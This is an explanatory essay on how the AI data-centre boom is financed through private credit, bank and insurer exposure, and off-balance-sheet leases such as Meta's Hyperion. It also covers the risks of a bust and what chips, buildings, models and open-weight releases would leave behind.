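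Even when debt is 40% of a project's total cost, some of the assets carry a much higher share. Suppose a company spends 50 in cash on chips, while a developer spends 50 on the building and power supply and borrows 40 of it. Debt is 40% of the total cost but 80% of the cost of the building and power supply, so a 20% fall in their value would wipe out the developer's stake. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks debt on data-centre buildings and power supplies is often 70 to 80% of their value.

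Companies also borrow against the chips, which lose value much faster than buildings. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, received about two-thirds of its 2025 revenue from Microsoft. One of CoreWeave's loans runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it. For those two years, CoreWeave will have to find customers for ageing chips or repay the loan some other way. Nvidia has promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until 2032, but if demand collapsed, Nvidia's own sales would fall at the same time.

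### Meta's Hyperion project

Hyperion, a data-centre campus that Meta is building in Louisiana, shows how much a single project can borrow. Meta sold 80% of it to funds run by the private credit firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. In October 2025 their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion, roughly 90% of the whole project's value of about $30 billion. Meta's own debt was 25% on a comparable measure, using the book value of its equity.

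Meta will be the only tenant. It has agreed to five consecutive four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049, but can give up all or part of the campus at each renewal. The owners would then sell whatever Meta gave up, and Meta would have to pay the difference if the price fell below a guaranteed minimum. Accounting rules allow Meta to leave both the rent and the guarantee off its balance sheet for now.

The debt in this arrangement carries 6.58% interest, and Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta would have paid at least one percentage point less on its own bonds. Over the life of the debt, the difference comes to more than $5 billion, which Meta will pay through higher rent. He thinks Meta accepts the extra cost because investors value it like a software company, and visible debt on this scale might lower its share price.

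Schmedders, citing Van Nieuwerburgh's later work, reports that the project is expected to have $1.12 of cash for every dollar due on the debt. If that cash fell by 11%, it would no longer cover the payments. Lenders therefore depend on Meta's promises. The guarantee would work well if Meta alone changed its plans, because another company would probably pay a good price for the campus. But if demand for computing fell everywhere, the sale price would be low, and Meta would owe the most when its other AI investments were also doing badly.

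An investor can also hold the same risk several times without noticing. When the rating agency S&P changed its outlook on Meta to negative, it did the same for Beignet and for the company that had borrowed about $12.5 billion for another Meta data centre, in El Paso. Someone who held Meta's bonds and both projects' debt would have had three investments that all depended on Meta. Schmedders points out that all three could lose value without Meta defaulting, for example if it cut its spending plans.

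It is also hard to know who would bear the loss. The investment manager Pimco put about $18 billion into Hyperion's debt, but by late October 2026 it had sold roughly half of that at a profit, so the buyers now carry that part of the risk.

### The banks behind the private lenders

Private credit funds get much of their money from insurers and pension funds, which usually can't withdraw it as fast as Cooke's depositors could. If those investors bear the losses, an AI bust should spread less than the crash of 1873 did.

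But banks are more involved than the term "private credit" suggests. *Building AI on credit* (Drehmann and Eren, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), found that banks often lend both to the companies set up to own data centres and to the investors who hold those companies' debt. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that such arrangements already involve about $1.4 trillion of debt and that banks hold roughly half of it, according to *史上最大投资潮* (许), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

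A fairly small loss at banks could matter more than a very large loss on shares. Suppose banks hold $750 billion of this debt and lose 20%, or $150 billion. If they kept $10 of capital for every $100 lent, and restored that ratio only by lending less, they would cut lending to other borrowers by $1.35 trillion. Shareholders who lost the same $150 billion would cut their spending by about $3 billion. The 20% is hypothetical, and the banks would probably lose less, since they usually have first claim on a borrower's assets.

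Some losses could also reach the public through life insurers. In *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, Dayen (2026) notes that many private credit firms belong to groups that also own life insurers, and argues that these groups unload bad loans onto the insurers. If an insurer fails, a state guaranty fund pays its policyholders, usually up to a limit, with money raised from other insurers.

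### The Bank of England's warning

On 26 November 2026 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one part of the financial system was increasingly likely to spread to others. The Bank expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The hyperscalers owed more than $4 trillion, including commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets.

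The Bank also described how losses on shares could spread without any default. When AI shares fall, investors who have borrowed to buy them may have to sell other assets, including government bonds. Some hedge funds reduced their borrowing during the autumn's falls, which made the price swings larger, but the effects on other markets were limited and the British financial system held up well.

Concern at the BIS about AI financing seems to have grown during 2026. In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees judged in *Financing the AI boom* (2026) that the risks to financial stability appeared moderate. By June, the BIS's annual report had warned that an AI bust could disrupt credit as much as the 2008 crisis did, according to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026). One of the report's concerns was that borrowers might pledge the same asset to several lenders. But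 in October, Drehmann and Eren found that news about AI financing had so far affected the markets for US government bonds and highly rated corporate bonds only slightly and briefly. They cautioned that this could change if companies kept borrowing at the current pace.

### Why the damage might stay limited

Bivens estimated what would happen if American shares fell by a quarter, from about 40 times earnings to 30. Households own about $40 trillion of shares, so they would lose roughly $10 trillion and cut their spending by about $200 billion a year, or 0.65% of GDP. He thinks an otherwise healthy economy could probably absorb that without a recession. By the same rule, the $4.2 trillion that companies supplying the AI boom lost in market value between June and mid-November 2026 would reduce spending by at most $84 billion, or under 0.3% of GDP.

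A crash would also reduce investment. Bivens thought that rising share prices and AI investment had together added almost 1% to GDP over the previous year, and that losing both quickly might cause a recession. His investment figures stop in the first half of 2025, and AI spending has grown a lot since then, so the direct damage would probably be larger now.

He was also reassured that American companies were paying for most of their investment out of profits. That has become less true of the hyperscalers, whose spending now exceeds their operating cash flow.

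Even so, the hyperscalers are much stronger financially than the railroads of 1873. The Northern Pacific had no other business to support it, while most of the hyperscalers earn large sums from their older businesses. Van Nieuwerburgh expected the five largest to spend $800 billion or more in 2026. Halving that spending would free about $400 billion a year to meet their $4 trillion of debts and commitments, most of which won't fall due for years. They would have to lose much of their existing business before they defaulted.

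But the same cut would take $400 billion a year away from chipmakers, builders and other suppliers. Van Nieuwerburgh also expects that if hyperscalers run short of work for their data centres, they might move it from rented buildings to ones they own. Landlords and smaller cloud companies would lose revenue first, and they have much less other income to pay their lenders. The hyperscalers' cash therefore protects their own bondholders much better than it protects lenders to the AI industry as a whole.

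The effect on the wider economy would also depend on what governments and central banks did. EPI blames the weak recovery after 2008 mainly on governments cutting spending too soon, rather than on the banking crisis, which central banks and governments contained fairly quickly. The Bank of England warns that rising public debt has left governments around the world less able to respond to future shocks.

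## What an AI collapse would leave behind

If investors stopped paying for AI, most of the chips already installed would be obsolete within about ten years. The buildings and power connections could last for decades, and the trained models would not wear out. Chips make up most of the cost, so the physical assets would be less durable overall than railway track or cable ducts. But unlike a railway, some very capable models can already be copied by anyone for almost nothing.

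| Asset | Useful life | Cost of keeping it in use | Other uses | Likely owner after a bust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 5–9 years | Electricity, cooling and space | Scientific computing, perhaps cryptocurrency mining | Hyperscalers, or lenders to smaller cloud companies |
| Buildings | Decades, with refits | Low | Limited | Hyperscalers, property companies or their lenders |
| Power connections | Decades | Low | Factories and other large users nearby | Site owners and utilities |
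| Closed models | Unlimited, but rivals overtake them within months | Computing for every answer | Many | The developer, or whoever buys it |
| Open-weight models | The same | The same | Many | Anyone with a copy |
| Software | Years, if someone maintains it | Programmers' time | Some | Its developers, or anyone if the code is public |
| Skilled people | A career, if related work exists | Salaries | Other software and research | Surviving companies hire them |

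### A campus after five years

In Van Nieuwerburgh's example, a 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, made up of $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for power. Suppose the equipment lasts 5 years and everything else lasts 30, and each loses the same amount of value every year, which accountants call straight-line depreciation. After five years the equipment is worth nothing, and the rest has 25 years left:

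$$\frac{2.6 \times 25/30}{8.2} \approx 26\%$$

The equipment may last longer than that. A table from theCUBE Research shows that in 2017 Amazon wrote off its servers over three years, and Google and Microsoft over four. By 2024 all three used six years. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that Amazon went back to five years for part of its fleet in 2025, citing the pace of progress in AI. Assuming a longer life also makes profits look higher, because it spreads the cost over more years. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) reports an estimate by the investor Michael Burry that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

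The lowest estimate comes from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives a useful life of one to three years. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, traces the claim that heavy use wears chips out this quickly to a single post quoting an unnamed engineer. At one American supercomputing centre, operators replaced only 0.36% of Nvidia's A100 chips a year and 0.82% of its newer H100s. Google Cloud shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after it first offered them to customers. (It probably installed some of them later and retired others earlier, so nine years is not a typical life.)

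The table shows how much of the campus's cost would remain, depending on how long the equipment lasts. For comparison, the last row shows the result if everything lasted 40 years, as a railway line or a cable duct might.

| Life of computing equipment | Left after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 52% | 26% | 21% |
| 5 years | 71% | 26% | 21% |
| 6 years | 75% | 38% | 21% |
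| 8 years | 81% | 52% | 21% |
| Everything lasts 40 years | 95% | 88% | 75% |

Even with the longest equipment life, only about a fifth of the cost would remain after ten years, compared with three-quarters for the railway or duct. The difference matters because new uses can take a long time to appear. American factories needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, and in that time a company would have replaced its AI chips at least four times. AI has an advantage, though, because its chips are already in use, whereas much of the dot-com fibre carried no traffic when its builders failed.

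If a bust came soon, most chips would still be fairly new. Zeoli calculates that if the number of installed chips grows by 50% a year, 61% of them are no more than two years old. The two-year column is therefore a better guide to such a bust than the 26% figure.

None of these percentages is a sale price. Rajgopal distinguishes a chip's book value (its cost minus depreciation) from what a buyer would pay for it and from what it can earn for its present owner. After a crash, the sale price could be far below the other two. For example, Global Crossing's network was only a few years old when the company's creditors accepted a price below 9% of what the network had cost.

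### Would cheap chips be cheap to use?

Chips can stay useful long after newer ones outperform them. An H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, and one-year contracts fell to $1.70 an hour by October 2025, according to Zeoli. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) cites hourly rental prices of $2.10 for the H100 and $1.35 for the A100 that December, and argues that prices had fallen to little more than the cost of running the chips.

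That seems too pessimistic. Zeoli puts the cost of running an A100 at about $0.40 an hour. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 newer chips costs $190,000 a year to run, or about $0.30 per chip per hour. Even after staff costs and idle time, the rents left a good margin. In August 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs until 2029, nine years after the chip's release.

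Rents then rose during 2026. In mid-October customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, though the typical advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)). SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise partly to demand for Claude and open models. But the typical advertised rent for the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06 between October 2024 and November 2026, while the rent for chips released between 2020 and 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 (Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026)).

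These are boom prices, and a bust would end the shortage. If an H100 costs $0.40 an hour to run, its rent could fall by 85% from $2.74 before the owner would do better to switch it off. Long-distance bandwidth prices fell by more than 90% in the telecoms bust. A 90% fall would take the H100's rent to about $0.27, below its running cost. But in Zeoli's breakdown, most of that cost is for data-centre space and only $0.05 is for electricity. A bust would make space cheaper too. If the price of space halved, the chip would cost about $0.23 an hour to run and would be worth keeping on at the $0.27 rent.

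CITP's argument about electricity also weakens in a bust. When power is scarce, a data-centre owner may scrap working chips because new ones earn more from the same supply. If half the data centre is empty, running the old chips no longer takes power away from new ones.

For large models, though, a very old chip can be too expensive to run even if it is free. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built from 128 second-hand V100 chips and run for a year. The V100 cost $10,000 at launch and sold for about $60 by March 2026. Only one chip failed, and the system could run a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). But at American electricity prices, it used about $0.20 of power per million tokens (word fragments). A new $600,000 system did the same work for $0.18, including its purchase price spread over three years. The old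 chips were much cheaper for a model with 8 billion parameters, so they might still serve people with simpler tasks.

Few people would be able to buy the chips. Owners rarely move a rack of chips once it is installed, and loan agreements at CoreWeave and two similar companies forbid ordinary sales of the equipment (Cape Fear Advisors, *The Second Contract*, 2026). Princeton CITP adds that a buyer needs power, cooling and expertise, so the likely buyers are mostly the companies that would be trying to sell. A start-up or university would therefore be more likely to benefit from renting chips cheaply than from buying them.

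### Buildings and power

The building and power connections last longer, but their value depends on finding a suitable tenant. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that a rack of ordinary servers used to draw 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a modern AI rack can draw more than 120. Future chips may need still more power and different cooling, so a 30-year-old shell could be expensive to refit. If new chips stopped arriving after a bust, refitting would be less of a problem, but demand for the building would also be lower.

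Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard Business School, told the publication Transformer that AI data centres are poorly suited to storage and most ordinary computing. Many are also far from their users, because companies built them where land and power were cheap. Distance matters less if the centres keep running chatbots. A reader of the Transformer article pointed out that a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT takes about 530 milliseconds to start answering.

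The power connection is only about 5% of the campus's cost, but it may be the easiest part to reuse. Getting a large grid connection can take several years, so a manufacturer might want the site even if it had no use for the building. The manufacturer would have to be willing to move there, though, and connections would be less scarce if many AI projects had been cancelled.

Perez told Transformer that AI data centres are not infrastructure, because they don't give businesses access to new markets as railways did. She compares them to expensive steel or hydroelectric plants. Her distinction helps in judging how widely the benefits might spread, but not how long they would last, because the chips in a data centre can't run for generations as a hydroelectric plant can.

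### Models that don't wear out

A trained model gives the same quality of answer years later, as long as someone runs it, but it loses its commercial value quickly. Zhang and colleagues tracked models sold on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between them. A leading model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year, mostly to newer models from rivals.

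But a model can lose market share while customers still find it useful. The market grew so quickly that the typical leading model earned only 8% less after a year than at the start, not counting models that developers had withdrawn by then. In translation, leading models didn't lose share. OpenRouter's customers also switch more readily than a large company that has built its systems around one model.

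The 96% loss therefore depends on rivals continuing to release better models. A bust that stopped those releases would keep existing models commercially useful for longer, though total spending on them might fall. If the developer of a closed model failed, its creditors could sell the model, but the buyer might keep it private or never use it.

Software can extend the life of chips and models. Cao and colleagues had to write their own program to make the V100s work together efficiently, because standard software assumes faster connections between chips. Losing software support can also shorten a chip's life. Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from a new version of its main programming software in August 2025, according to Zeoli, so owners who want to use the latest programs may have to do more of the software work themselves.

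Skilled people would be easier to keep than they were in nuclear construction, because AI already has paying customers. After the dot-com crash, new companies could hire good developers for less. The field would be most at risk of losing the people who know how to train the largest models. If nobody paid for that work for several years, they would probably move to other jobs, as American reactor builders did. Companies would still need engineers to run existing models.

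### Who would control prices

Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs CITP's technology policy clinic, doubts that the public would benefit as much from an AI collapse as it did from earlier busts. Railroads, electricity companies and telecoms carriers also merged after their crashes, but farmers, factories and websites kept most of the gains from using them. Kshirsagar argues in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that three things protected these customers: regulators eventually limited prices, infrastructure owners couldn't easily see which customers were doing well, and the owners had trouble entering their customers' businesses.

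The large AI companies face fewer of these limits. A company that sells access to a model can see how heavily different customers use it. Microsoft and Google also sell office software, so they can copy a promising product and compete with the customer who invented it. Kshirsagar expects the hyperscalers to survive a bust because they have the cash to keep replacing their chips. He expects new companies to find little worth buying from the companies that failed. He also thinks the hyperscalers might avoid a bust altogether by taking enough of their customers' gains to pay for the data centres. Investors would then do well, but less of the benefit would reach everyone else.

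His point about customers' data is stronger than his point about pricing. Charging for each token is much like charging for each kilowatt-hour, except that regulators limit electricity prices. But by his own account, American railroad regulation became effective only about two decades after the law of 1887. Farmers had been gaining from railroads long before that.

So far, competition has also prevented AI companies from keeping most of the gains. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of AI output of a given quality falls by about 70% a year. Developers rarely cut the price of an existing model, and customers save money mainly because better models arrive. A bust could stop this by leaving fewer companies able to release new models. Surplus computing power would hold prices down only until the chips wore out or their owners switched them off.

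Kshirsagar offers *open-weight models* as a counterweight. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can copy them at almost no cost and run the model on their own or rented computers, subject to the licence. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

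A lag of three months is small enough for open-weight models to replace closed ones in many everyday tasks. Open-weight models would limit what a surviving company could charge, because customers could switch to a free model and pay only for the computing. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer that stopped improving its closed models would lose about 40% of its market share a year to open-weight models. The estimate assumes that somebody keeps paying to improve the open-weight models, which is doubtful in a bust that hits the whole industry. Existing copies would remain useful even if nobody did.

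Open-weight models cost money to run, however. The largest need many chips working together, and a few hyperscalers could still own most of those chips. Customers would then have many more models to choose from than places to run them. Even so, open-weight models are the part of the AI boom that best fits the hope that a collapse leaves something durable behind, because people who already have copies would keep them if the developer went bankrupt.

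### Research and everyday use after a bust

A fall in share prices doesn't necessarily mean that technical progress has stopped or that demand has fallen. After AI shares had fallen sharply, rents for H100 GPUs and the newer H200s were still rising in the last week of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Researchers also made progress during earlier AI slumps, although with much less money.

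Cheap computing could even help the companies that still had money. If a developer's research budget halved while the price of computing fell by three-quarters, the developer could buy twice as much computing as before. Transformer suggests that wealthy investors or AI companies might speed up their own research this way. But it predicts that a crash would delay progress towards human-level AI overall, because most investors would become more cautious. It also notes that almost no forecasts of when such AI will arrive allow for a slowdown.

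Carpinelli and colleagues expect independent AI developers to be more vulnerable to a collapse than conglomerates with other sources of income. Training a leading model costs roughly $100 million to $1 billion. Zhang and colleagues estimate that to repay this, a model has to be earning at a rate of about $0.3 to $3 billion a year within a month of launch. A company that couldn't raise money for its next model would soon lose customers to one that could. If no company could raise it, progress in the largest models would slow, and researchers would have to rely more on better methods and smaller experiments.

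A collapse could help or hurt safety research. Many safety researchers work for AI developers, and a company short of cash may cut work that doesn't bring in revenue. It may also test its products less thoroughly to sell them sooner. However, slower progress would give researchers more time to study each generation of models, and open weights would let people outside the companies do some of that work. Open weights also carry a risk, because nobody can recall a released model if it turns out to be dangerous.

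Everyday use is the least likely to stop, at least for people who pay. Zhang and colleagues use a typical gross margin of 73%, so running a model costs about 27 cents for each dollar customers pay. A developer could therefore stop training new models and still make money from the ones it has. Free services are less secure because they depend on advertising, paying customers or investors to cover their costs. After a bust, their users might get tighter limits, more advertising or a smaller model.
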